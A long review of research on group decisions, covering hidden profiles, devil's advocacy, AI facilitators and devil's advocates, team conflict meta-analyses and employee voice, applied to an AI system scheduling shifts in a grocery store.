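Although disagreement can help a group, its decisions can get worse when members hear everyone's opinion at the start. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports three experiments in which some participants received invented information about which option their colleagues preferred. These participants were less likely to solve the hidden profile than those who received no such information, because they paid less attention to the facts that followed. This happened even when one colleague supposedly favored the right answer.

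A fourth experiment confirmed the result in face-to-face groups. Jarrett (2010), in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that 180 students in 60 groups took part, and each group chose among three job candidates. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with members sharing their initial preferences.

So a group seems to do best when its members hold different views but share their facts before their conclusions. A supervisor who opens a meeting by asking "who thinks two people is enough for Tuesday?" will learn how many people disagree, but may make everyone less attentive to the clerk's reasons for disagreeing.

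### Larger samples and real board members

The failure to pool facts is common well beyond these few experiments. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2007 review that put the average success rate on hidden profiles between zero and 30%.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including studies of working teams. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.50 when researchers measured the sharing of facts that only one member knew, and 0.32 when they measured how openly the team talked in general. The difference matters for what an AI manager might suppress, because a team can talk a lot without anyone sharing a fact that only they know.

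The link was much weaker for objective results such as profits or scores in a simulation. That correlation was 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in performance, and it came from only eight studies. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared less information when their members differed from one another and when fewer members could have found the answer alone, although such teams have the most to gain from sharing.

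Experience in making decisions doesn't seem to solve the problem. Coffeng and colleagues gave a hiring task with three candidates to 141 board members of Dutch nonprofit organizations. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate. In 35 groups, at least two of the three members started with the same favorite, and 29 of those groups chose that person. The board members were fairly confident and satisfied, whether or not they had chosen well. Half of the groups used a structured procedure, which didn't improve their decisions. In some of these groups, each member had to speak for an assigned candidate, an approach related to devil's advocacy.

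In seven groups, the three board members each started with a different favorite, so one of them must have preferred the best candidate, but none of these groups chose that candidate. Brodbeck and colleagues had found a success rate of 50% in similar groups. At that rate, the chance of all seven groups failing would have been less than 1%.

The conditions may explain why the results differed from those of the pilot experiment. The board members had at most 15 minutes for discussion, while pilot groups that disagreed completely talked for nearly 28 minutes on average. If disagreement helps by keeping people talking, a short meeting may leave too little time for it to help. The researchers also didn't tell the board members that their colleagues held different facts.

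Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), however, found in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* that 23 of the 44 groups whose heart rates they studied chose the right candidate for a university post. Their participants could take written notes into the discussion, whereas those in the pilot experiment had to rely on memory, which may explain some of the difference in results. If so, letting people bring their notes to a meeting might bring out some of the facts that would otherwise emerge only through disagreement.

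### How well the results apply to work

Most participants were students whom researchers had grouped for an hour or two. Colleagues who know each other may do better. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a crime. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers did best, but when members held critical clues alone, groups that included people who knew each other did best. But Coffeng and colleagues cite research in which familiarity was associated with less information sharing, so it is unclear whether experiments with strangers overstate or understate the problem.

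Hidden-profile tasks also have a correct answer, and participants usually know that one exists, which gives them a reason to keep looking. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups share more information when the task has a demonstrably correct answer. A store manager deciding how many people to schedule for Tuesday morning has no such answer to check against. The staff may reasonably disagree about how long a line at the register is acceptable, even after they have shared everything they know.

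The groups also had no boss. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz that comes closer to an ordinary workplace because its groups had leaders. When the leader's own information pointed to an inferior option, groups made better decisions under leaders who invited participation than under directive ones, possibly because people don't tell a directive leader that they disagree, so the leader's mistake goes uncorrected.

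In these experiments, no one's job depended on what they said. The students in the pilot experiment shared a goal, and the most they could lose was a music voucher. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, question the assumption that group members cooperate in this way. At work, the clerk might keep quiet about Marcus because they are friends, or because he wants the job himself. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often employees will speak up. They are better evidence of what happens once people do, and in them even willing, cooperative groups miss a great deal.

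Finally, the researchers knew everyone's preferences in advance, so they could put together groups with the disagreement they wanted, whereas a store manager has to work with whoever is on shift. Choosing a job candidate also differs from coordinating work, where people often disagree about who has to do what. The experiments apply most directly when a coordination decision depends on facts held by different people, as the Tuesday schedule does, and hardly at all when the only question is whose turn it is to start early.

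### If an AI announces its plan first

None of these experiments involved an AI manager, so applying them to one requires inference. An AI that publishes a finished plan before asking anyone for facts would most plausibly worsen premature preference negotiation, because the plan is in effect a preference that everyone learns at the start. In the experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, people were less attentive to facts after learning their peers' preferences. A plan that staff are expected to follow could have a stronger effect, though staff who distrust the software might examine its plan more closely.

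A human supervisor who posts a draft on Thursday creates the same problem. But a supervisor often has to ask around before writing it, and people mention facts in those conversations. Software that can produce a complete schedule from sales records doesn't need the conversations, so they may never happen.

The effect on discussion bias is harder to predict. An AI could collect facts from each person and give them equal prominence, which human groups rarely do. But if it justifies its schedule with sales figures that everyone can already see, it adds to the repetition of shared information. Experiments with AI members in hidden-profile teams provide more direct evidence.

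One remedy is to ask for facts before publishing the plan. In Sinchaisri and Wang's model, asking first was also better in some cases, because workers who hadn't seen the forecast had less reason to misreport. The experiments suggest that even when everyone is honest, asking first may lead people to pay more attention to one another's facts.

Asking each person privately could still lose the benefit of group discussion. In the pilot experiment, even mistaken dissenters helped their groups, apparently because they kept everyone talking. The late riser's complaint about Tuesday contains no useful information, but in a meeting it might prolong the conversation until the clerk mentions the dairy delivery. A complaint made only to the scheduling software can't prolong a discussion with the clerk.

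## Experiments on assigned opposition, by people and by AI

If an AI manager has ended disagreement in an organization, assigning someone to argue the opposing side might recover some of its benefits. Management researchers have studied ways of doing this since at least the 1970s, and since 2024 several teams have assigned the role to an AI.

### Three ways to run a planning meeting

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three procedures for small groups working on a business case. Suppose four people at the grocery store use these procedures to plan next quarter's early shifts.

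In dialectical inquiry, the group of four splits into two pairs. One pair drafts a plan and lists its assumptions, such as "nothing arrives on Tuesdays". The other pair builds a rival plan on the opposite assumptions. The pairs debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, and then write a plan together.

In devil's advocacy, the second pair criticizes the first pair's plan and assumptions but offers no plan of its own. The first pair revises the plan and brings it back until both pairs can accept it. In the consensus procedure, all four people talk together from the start, with instructions to state their disagreements and not to give in just to avoid conflict.

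Judges rated the assumptions and recommendations from both kinds of organized conflict higher than those from consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together, a trade-off that Oxford University Press (2020) describes in a post on group decision techniques. Lower acceptance can cancel out the gain in quality, since people who resent a plan may carry it out half-heartedly.

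In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) found that the trade-off seen in students also occurred among fast-rising middle managers. The procedures worked better once the managers had practiced them.

Assigned opposition may damage goodwill more in some tasks than in others. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerized business game instead of a written case, using 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers. Participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, and found the debates exhilarating. This evidence is weak because only four student groups and two manager groups used each procedure. The groups that used dialectical inquiry also invested more in plant and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of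 long-term planning, but they didn't report whether the investment paid off.

### Everyone argues for everything

Researchers often cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that these procedures improve decisions. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, accepted that evidence but noted that every member of a group in the earlier experiments had received the same information about the problem. Organized conflict may have helped each person think harder about facts they already had, which a written critique also does for someone working alone.

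Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, reported results that fit this reading. Groups that used organized conflict made better recommendations than their members had made alone, on average, while consensus groups did not. But this doesn't show that an assigned opponent can bring out information that only one person at the meeting has, such as the clerk's news about the dairy truck.

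Greitemeyer and his coauthors tested a form of assigned advocacy on hidden profiles. They put 84 students into 28 groups of three, and each group made four decisions, such as which apartment to rent or whom to hire as a manager. The first three decisions were hidden profiles, but in the fourth, each person's facts already favored the best option.

Half of the groups talked freely. In the other half, each member argued for each of the three options in turn, for three minutes each, whatever they believed. These groups then had four more minutes to decide. Members switched options because someone who argued for the same one throughout would never mention a damaging fact about it that only they knew.

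The groups with assigned advocates mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in the groups that talked freely. The groups with advocates improved with practice, from 37% on the first decision to 49% on the fourth, while the other groups did not. By the last decision, the two kinds of group differed by 1.15 standard deviations, which is large.

Their decisions did not improve significantly. Across both kinds of group, only 6 of the 84 hidden-profile decisions were correct, well below the third that guessing would produce. In all 6, at least one member had favored the correct answer beforehand. In 64 of the 84 cases, all three members initially favored the same wrong answer, and hearing more facts rarely changed their minds. Members' initial preferences predicted how well a group decided, but the share of privately held facts it discussed did not.

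The experiment was small and had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement in decisions. After arguing their assigned positions for nine minutes, the students returned to their original views. By contrast, when group members in the pilot experiment were all wrong but genuinely disagreed, about a quarter of the groups found the best candidate. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that assigning people a role can get them to make arguments without making them doubt their own views.

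Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, had better results with a devil's advocate. Groups with one made better choices than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues suggested that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. That could explain the difference in results, because Greitemeyer and his coauthors had kept every point in favor of the best option private to one member. Assigned opposition may change a group's choice only when its members are unsure.

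### Dissenters who mean it

The best-known criticism of devil's advocacy comes from Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, and her colleagues. They compared people playing devil's advocate with people who really disagreed.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on how much compensation to award someone. Each participant favored a low amount and exchanged written arguments with what seemed to be three other people, but the researchers had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. When B argued for a high amount, some participants believed that B held this view, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the results had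 to come from what participants believed about B.

Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something they had read. In their earlier work of this kind, Nemeth and her colleagues found that the devil's advocate, who is meant to make people reconsider, mainly prompted them to think of further support for their original view.

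One possible explanation for why devil's advocates do less good than authentic dissenters is that people don't know what a devil's advocate really thinks. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The study also measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. The authentic dissenter did more good than any of the three devil's advocates.

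So insincerity can't be the whole explanation, because a devil's advocate who believed every word still did worse. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". Nobody can win such a person over, so the exchange may feel like an exercise. Another possible reason is that someone who disagrees without being asked risks looking foolish or difficult, and others can take that risk as a sign that the matter is important. Someone told to disagree doesn't take that risk, so others don't get that sign.

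Role-players did worse than real dissenters in these experiments. But a manager whose staff all agree may have no real dissenter to turn to. For that manager, the fairer comparison is between a role-player and no opposition at all, and the role-player did better in the planning experiments.

### An AI as devil's advocate

An AI instructed to object is also playing a role, and everyone in the meeting knows it. But unlike a person, it doesn't get tired of objecting or lose friends by doing so.

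*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which groups predicted risks with the help of an AI model's recommendation. A separate chatbot, based on a large language model, objected to the majority's opinion in some groups and to the recommendation in others. The chatbots that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. This version is the closest to an AI manager, because the plan being challenged comes from software. But if the same model writes a schedule and criticizes it, it may miss the same problem twice. This can also happen when AI agents critique one another.

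Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, gave an AI a more aggressive role. They asked 45 design students, working individually, to redesign a city website where residents report potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, a third of the students simply reflected on their work. Another third read written steps for thinking through conflicts among the people the site would affect. The rest received eight objections, in two rounds of four, from an AI agent that spoke for those people in a deliberately adversarial tone. All 45 students then revised their drafts.

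| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written steps | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| How far they reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| How far the activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Compared with reflection alone, the agent's effect on editing was 1.45 standard deviations, and its effect on reported reconsideration was 0.93. Both effects are large, though Han and Martelaro caution that samples this small tend to inflate such estimates. Some edits answered a specific objection. One student had planned to merge duplicate reports automatically. After the agent objected that residents might feel their effort had been wasted, the student decided to add the residents' names to the existing report instead.

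But the written steps did almost as well as the agent, producing the same amount of reconsideration and nearly as many edits, with no significant difference on either measure. The agent did raise concerns that neither of the other groups thought of, and its specific objections may have been easier to act on. One student who had only the written steps said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were.

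Han and Martelaro counted edits and asked students how they felt about their designs, but nobody independently judged whether the designs had improved. They warn that designers may treat an idea as tested because it held up in an argument with software, even though no resident has seen it. The students could mark ideas they didn't want the agent to challenge, and 11 of the 15 did. Several protected their plans to use AI or a chatbot, saying the benefits outweighed the risks. Marking ideas kept the students in control, but it also let them exempt the choices they were most attached to.

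### Better decisions from an AI that didn't know the answer

The clearest improvement in decisions comes from an AI that objected only some of the time. For *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) recruited 414 people online and put them in 138 groups of three. Each group discussed three candidates for a faculty job in a text chat. For each candidate, all three members had the same four facts, and each member also had two that the others did not have. The group earned a bonus if all three members voted for the best candidate.

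In two-thirds of the groups, an AI followed the chat and could step in. It summarized the discussion when several threads became tangled, prompted members who had gone quiet, and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. One AI model scored how helpful each kind of message would be at that moment, from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, the system sent that kind of message, either to the whole group or privately to one member. The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings or the identity of the best candidate.

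Without the AI, all members voted for the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 (57%), whether its messages were public or private. The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could be small or very large.

It is unknown how much of this came from the devil's advocacy, because no group received it without the AI's summaries and prompts. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the AI were much more likely to agree on a candidate. They also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Groups that received public messages shared more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. Groups that received private messages shared 1.9, which was not a significant increase,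 yet they did just as well. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from helping people reach agreement rather than from prompting disagreement.

The members already had reason to disagree, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. When an AI manager discourages disagreement, everyone appears to agree, and this experiment didn't test whether its AI could help in that situation.

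*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with less encouraging results, tested AI facilitators with 281 groups of five or six people. According to Córdova and colleagues, facilitation led the groups to share more information but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate. Greitemeyer and his coauthors had found much the same with human advocates almost 20 years earlier.

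### Speaking for the junior person in the room

An AI could also pass on an objection that a person is afraid to make. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a chatbot to do this. Someone who disagrees with the majority sends the chatbot a private message, which it rewords and posts as its own view. When it has no message to pass on, it makes up an objection, so that the group can't tell which objections came from a person. The designers expected this to make people feel safer.

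*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups decided whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a bold one. The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, so the junior risked losing it by disagreeing with them.

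Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with a chatbot. In half of the groups, the chatbot posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, it did this and also relayed the junior's private messages. Only the junior knew about the private channel. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales and how much they typed.

| Juniors' results | No AI | AI argues on its own | AI also relays the junior's views |
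|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Having the AI relay their views made the juniors feel less safe and more marginalized, the opposite of what the designers intended. Interviews suggest why. One junior had expected the AI's support to win their opinion more recognition, and felt intimidated when it didn't. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to decide what to tell the chatbot while following the discussion, then wait for its next turn. Some disliked its wording or wondered who would be responsible if its argument changed the decision.

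When the AI argued only on its own behalf, juniors felt less marginalized and rated the process higher, but they did not feel safer. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of system, a junior said of the devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

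The outcome mostly did stay the same, with about 80% of group decisions across the experiment matching what the seniors wanted. Neither task had a correct answer, so Lee and his coauthors couldn't tell whether the seniors should have given way. Each version of the AI had only 12 juniors, so the averages in the table are uncertain.

A more serious problem in a workplace like the grocery store is that the relay hides who is speaking only if several people could have made the remark. If a chatbot announces that the dairy delivery has moved to Tuesday, everyone will know that the clerk told it. Facts that only one person knows are the most worth relaying, but they are also the hardest to relay anonymously.

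### Dissent that costs nothing

The main objection to an AI opponent is that it has no private knowledge of the workplace and people can ignore it without consequence. Its defenders can reply that dissent is scarce because it hurts the person who voices it. A human devil's advocate may end up disliked, and a junior employee who objects may lose a bonus. If an AI raises the objection instead, people can direct their irritation at it rather than at a colleague.

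The experiment by Córdova and colleagues weakens the objection about knowledge. Their AI knew none of the candidates' ratings, but groups still did better with it because their members had the facts and needed help using them. However, the members were all in the same chat, and the bonus gave them a reason to find the answer. In the store, an AI that challenges the Tuesday schedule on the manager's screen can't prompt the clerk to share their news if the clerk never sees the challenge.

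Whether people ignore an AI opponent seems to depend on what they have at stake. The seniors had a majority and a preferred option, and could dismiss the chatbot without upsetting anyone. The design students worked alone on drafts they wanted to improve. They knew the objections were AI-generated, but one said "it's just so hard not to think about these points". They rated about half the objections useful and a quarter not useful. A store manager with a payroll target to meet is probably in a position closer to that of the seniors.

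An objection is less informative when making it carries no social penalty. In the earlier calculation, an honest worker's objection raised the probability of an error from 5% to 24%. An objection from an AI that objects to every plan leaves it at 5%, so people have to judge each argument on its merits and will soon learn to skip most of them. Objecting only when a group agrees quickly, as the AI in the hiring experiment did, tries people's patience less, but quick agreement is a poor sign of error when most plans are sound.

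The argument about the social risk of dissent is strongest when the AI speaks first and a person follows. In the Korean experiment, the AI's own objections made juniors feel less alone, even though the seniors rarely changed course. Asking the crew for facts before publishing a schedule could help in a similar way, because answering a question takes less courage than objecting to the boss's plan.

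## Field studies of team conflict and employees speaking up

Dissent often helps groups in the laboratory, but working teams that report more conflict tend to perform worse. This correlation is the best evidence that an AI manager could help its staff by ending their arguments. It comes mostly from surveys in which researchers ask team members how much they disagree and compare the answers with the team's performance. Research on employees speaking up suggests the opposite, because firms that listen to their employees tend to be more productive.

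### Three estimates of the same correlation

Around 2000, management textbooks taught that relationship conflict harms teams but task conflict mostly helps them. De Dreu and Weingart tested this in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003) by combining the results of 30 studies. Task conflict had an average correlation of −0.23 with team performance, almost the same as relationship conflict at −0.22. The task conflict average excludes one outlier with a correlation of +0.44, but including it only changes the average to −0.20.

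Nine years later, de Wit, Greer and Jehn repeated the analysis with 116 studies. Their analysis, also a chapter of de Wit's *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013), found almost no correlation between task conflict and team performance (−0.01). Teams with more relationship or process conflict still performed worse.

Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, gathered 268 samples of teams from research available by January 2023. They found negative averages for all four kinds of conflict.

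| Kind of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart | De Wit and coauthors | Yuan and colleagues | Settings where the correlation is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 38% |
| Relationship | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 | 14% |
| Process | not covered | −0.15 | −0.33 | 7% |
| Status | not covered | not covered | −0.38 | 1% |

The last column is a rough calculation from Yuan and colleagues' estimates of how much the true correlation varies between settings, and assumes the variation follows a bell curve.

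Process conflict, the kind that matters most for AI managers, has one of the most negative averages in the table, and there are few settings where more of it seems to go with better performance. This is evidence against the view that organizations need arguments about schedules and assignments.

Some of the apparent change since 2012 comes from a difference in statistical adjustment. Noise in survey answers makes correlations look weaker than they are, so researchers adjust for it. Yuan and colleagues based their adjustment on how consistently teammates described their own team, and it was larger than de Wit and his coauthors' adjustment. The larger body of evidence still looks worse for conflict before adjustment, but the change is smaller than it appears in the table. The unadjusted correlation went from −0.13 to −0.23 for process conflict, from −0.15 to −0.20 for relationship conflict,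 and from −0.01 to −0.06 for task conflict.

### How much the correlations tell a manager

Task conflict, with a correlation of −0.09, statistically accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance, and process conflict, with a correlation of −0.33, accounts for about 11%. These shares are the squares of the correlations.

If conflict and performance both follow bell curves, 47% of teams with above-average task conflict perform better than average, compared with 53% of teams with below-average task conflict. For process conflict, the figures are 39% and 61%. A manager could reasonably ignore the gap for task conflict, but not the one for process conflict.

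The correlation for task conflict also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and +0.30 in 80% of settings. The type of work seems to explain some of this variation. The average correlation was −0.34 for production and service teams, whose work would include stocking shelves, but only −0.05 for decision-making teams and −0.06 for project teams. However, earlier meta-analyses don't support this pattern. De Dreu and Weingart found an average of +0.04 for production teams, based on only four studies, and de Wit and his coauthors found no reliable difference between types of work.

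### Where task conflict looked useful

In the 2012 analysis, task conflict had an average correlation with performance of +0.09 in top management teams and −0.21 in teams lower in the hierarchy. De Wit and his coauthors had expected a difference because senior managers may be better at handling complicated interpersonal situations. But the 95% confidence interval for top teams ran from −0.01 to 0.18, so the true average could be zero, and Yuan and colleagues later found no reliable difference between top teams and others. Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't help most people whose shifts and tasks are assigned by software, because they aren't top managers.

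A second exception has held up better. Task conflict looks less harmful in studies where the teams that argue about their work are not the ones with personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart found an average correlation of −0.10 in studies where the two kinds of conflict overlapped weakly and −0.35 where they overlapped strongly. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the predicted correlation when there was no overlap was about +0.07, which is too close to zero to count as a benefit.

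The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. De Wit and his coauthors found that task conflict looked more useful in studies of decision quality or financial performance than in studies of overall performance. If disagreement brings out hidden information, it should improve decision quality. Yuan and colleagues found an average correlation of +0.19 between task conflict and decision quality, but the confidence interval ran from −0.29 to +0.67. Only 8 of their 211 task-conflict samples measured decision quality, while 99 measured a team's general effectiveness, for which the average correlation was −0.21. Field researchers have therefore collected very little evidence on decision quality, the outcome that most laboratory experiments on dissent measure.

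### Struggling teams argue more

Every study in De Dreu and Weingart's analysis measured conflict as it occurred, without trying to change it. As they pointed out, poor performance may cause conflict, because a failing team has reason to reconsider its plans and look for someone to blame.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that 50 of 100 stores have unreliable suppliers, and that arguing about deliveries raises a store's chance of meeting its targets from 30% to 40% if its suppliers are unreliable, and from 70% to 80% if they are reliable. Suppose also that 40 of the stores with unreliable suppliers argue, but only 10 of the others do. On average, 24 of the 50 stores that argue meet their targets, compared with 31 of the 50 that don't. The correlation between arguing and success is −0.14, more negative than the real average for task conflict, even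 though arguing improves the chances of every store that does it.

Someone who is annoyed with their colleagues may describe the team as both quarrelsome and ineffective, and two results suggest that this kind of bias affects the data. The average correlation between task conflict and team performance was −0.17 when researchers measured both at once, but only −0.03 when they measured conflict first and performance later. The correlation was also −0.26 when team members rated their own performance, compared with −0.08 when the measure came from another source.

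The difference in timing disappeared when Yuan and colleagues accounted for other differences between the studies, but the difference for self-ratings remained. Measuring performance later doesn't settle the direction of causation, because a team that is failing and arguing in March may still be failing in June.

The negative correlation between process conflict and performance is also harder to dismiss. It averaged −0.24 even in studies that measured performance later. The problems that started the arguments could still explain some of this correlation, but the surveys provide no reason to think that a typical team benefits from arguing about who does what.

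### What the questionnaires count

Most of these studies used questions that Jehn developed in the 1990s. One question about task conflict is how often members of the respondent's group "disagree about the work being done".

Surveys of team conflict may pick up disagreements that dragged on and miss the ones that quickly fixed a problem. Suppose a stock clerk tells his supervisor about a dairy delivery, and the supervisor thanks him and adds a third person to the shift. When a survey arrives two months later, neither is likely to remember this one-minute exchange as a disagreement, but they will remember the argument about early starts that came up every Thursday. A team whose members were too frightened to object would also get a low conflict score.

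Behfar and colleagues developed a different questionnaire, which covers specific behavior such as debates and discussions. Across studies that used it, the average correlation between task conflict and performance was +0.17, compared with −0.12 for Jehn's questions. This difference, too, disappeared when Yuan and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. They still recommend the newer questionnaire for measuring task conflict, partly because its results overlap less with those for relationship conflict.

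Jehn's questions measure more than a general bad mood. De Dreu and Weingart found that team members' satisfaction had a correlation of −0.54 with relationship conflict and −0.32 with task conflict. The two figures would have been similar if people had given the same answers to both sets of questions. But a questionnaire that distinguishes arguments about work from personal friction can still miss the short, useful exchange between the clerk and the supervisor.

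### When an argument about work becomes personal

A useful objection can also damage relationships later. De Dreu and Weingart found an average correlation of about 0.5 between task and relationship conflict, so teams that have one often have the other. They cite research by Simons and Peterson that found a strong link in teams whose members distrusted one another and a weak link in teams with high trust. People who don't trust a colleague may take that colleague's criticism of their plan personally.

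A correlation can't show which kind of conflict came first. *Team diversity, conflict, and trust*, an article on the health sector, cites earlier research in which task conflict led to relationship conflict over time. In a preliminary analysis of studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues found that the link between relationship conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time. An argument that improves this week's plan could therefore also cause relationship conflict that harms the team's performance more in later weeks.

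Disputes about assignments may be especially likely to become personal. De Wit and his coauthors suggest that people see the tasks they are given as a judgment of their ability or standing, and may take a menial one as an insult. Software could help, since a cashier told to unload the dairy truck may be less offended if a program chose them than if the supervisor did.

Ending the dispute could also hide its cause. *Conflict in intensive care units* (2026) proposes that disagreements that look clinical or personal often stem from failures of process, such as unclear authority over a decision. Its framework draws on research on work teams, and nobody has yet validated it in intensive care. In the grocery store, the clerk and the cashier may seem to dislike each other when both are fed up with the loading dock's faulty lift. Putting them on different shifts would stop the arguments and leave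 the lift faulty.

### Firms that listen to their workers

Researchers who study employee voice look at whether information gets from the people who do the work to the people who can change how it is done. In a car plant, for example, engineers plan the assembly process, but the people who carry out the plan can see where it wastes time. In *Earnings Effects of Direct Worker Voice in Production*, Nelson and Wilmers matched a survey of 30,000 US manufacturing plants with records of business performance and workers' earnings. Vereckey reports in *For manufacturers, listening to workers pays off in productivity* that plants that used input from production workers had 16% higher productivity, measured as revenue per worker, and paid those workers 3.6% more. Wilmers told Vereckey that the findings could also apply to retail, such as when a store starts handling deliveries and in-store pickup and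 has to learn what works.

These figures compare different plants, so they share some of the problems of the surveys of conflict. A well-run plant may listen to its workers and also produce more for other reasons. According to MIT Sloan's *The Effects of Worker Voice on Manufacturing Pay and Productivity*, the difference in pay remained after Nelson and Wilmers controlled for factors such as workers' education and the plant's profitability, but controls can't rule out every other explanation. The plants also reported their own practices, so the share that said they used workers' input every day, 62%, may be too high.

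Nelson and Wilmers attribute a third of the extra pay to higher productivity and the rest to workers' greater bargaining power. A worker whose suggestions keep the production line running is hard to replace, and so can bargain for more pay. Managers may therefore avoid asking for input even when it would help the business. By the same reasoning, some employers could value an AI manager because it collects what workers know without making any of them harder to replace.

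Stronger evidence of cause and effect comes from Finland. A 1991 law gave employees of firms with at least 150 workers a right to representation on boards or advisory councils, mainly to improve communication between staff and management. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in outcomes at firms the law covered with changes at firms it did not. The law raised labor productivity. It did not affect how many people quit, and it improved other measures of job quality slightly at most, so the productivity gain probably came from better information rather than happier workers. A 2008 law that introduced shop-floor representatives had more limited effects, which suggests that the form of representation matters.

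### What happens to a warning

*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) describes a 2024 working paper by Romney, Newton and Ulrich that followed 555 individual episodes of employees speaking up over four years. The working paper distinguishes "promotive" voice, which offers an idea for improvement, from "prohibitive" voice, which points out a problem holding the organization back. Supervisors treated problems as more urgent than ideas, and the organization was more likely to act on urgent episodes (83.1%, compared with 71.1% on average).

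Both rates are high, perhaps because people tend to use a formal tracking system for suggestions they expect someone to act on. The clerk might report the lift but not bother to say the whole delivery schedule makes no sense. Acting on a suggestion also doesn't prove it was good. Still, these records come closer than any survey of conflict to showing whether objections change decisions. They also suggest that an objection can be useful without starting a debate, because a supervisor who sees that a problem is urgent may simply fix it.

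Being able to speak up can benefit a firm even if workers rarely do so. Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2021, *Sotto Voce*) gave randomly chosen workers an anonymous way to contact their employer by mobile phone. Only 5% of these workers said they had ever used it, but quit rates were 10% lower than in the control group and absenteeism was 5% lower. If the users had been no more likely to quit than their colleagues, keeping every one of them would have cut quits by only 5%. So unless the users were unusually likely to quit, the tool must also have affected workers who never used it, perhaps because they liked knowing it was there.

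*Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice* reports a similar result from a randomized trial in Indian garment factories. Just after a disappointing pay raise, randomly chosen workers took an anonymous survey about their working conditions, supervisors and job satisfaction. Fewer of them later left than workers who were not chosen for the survey.

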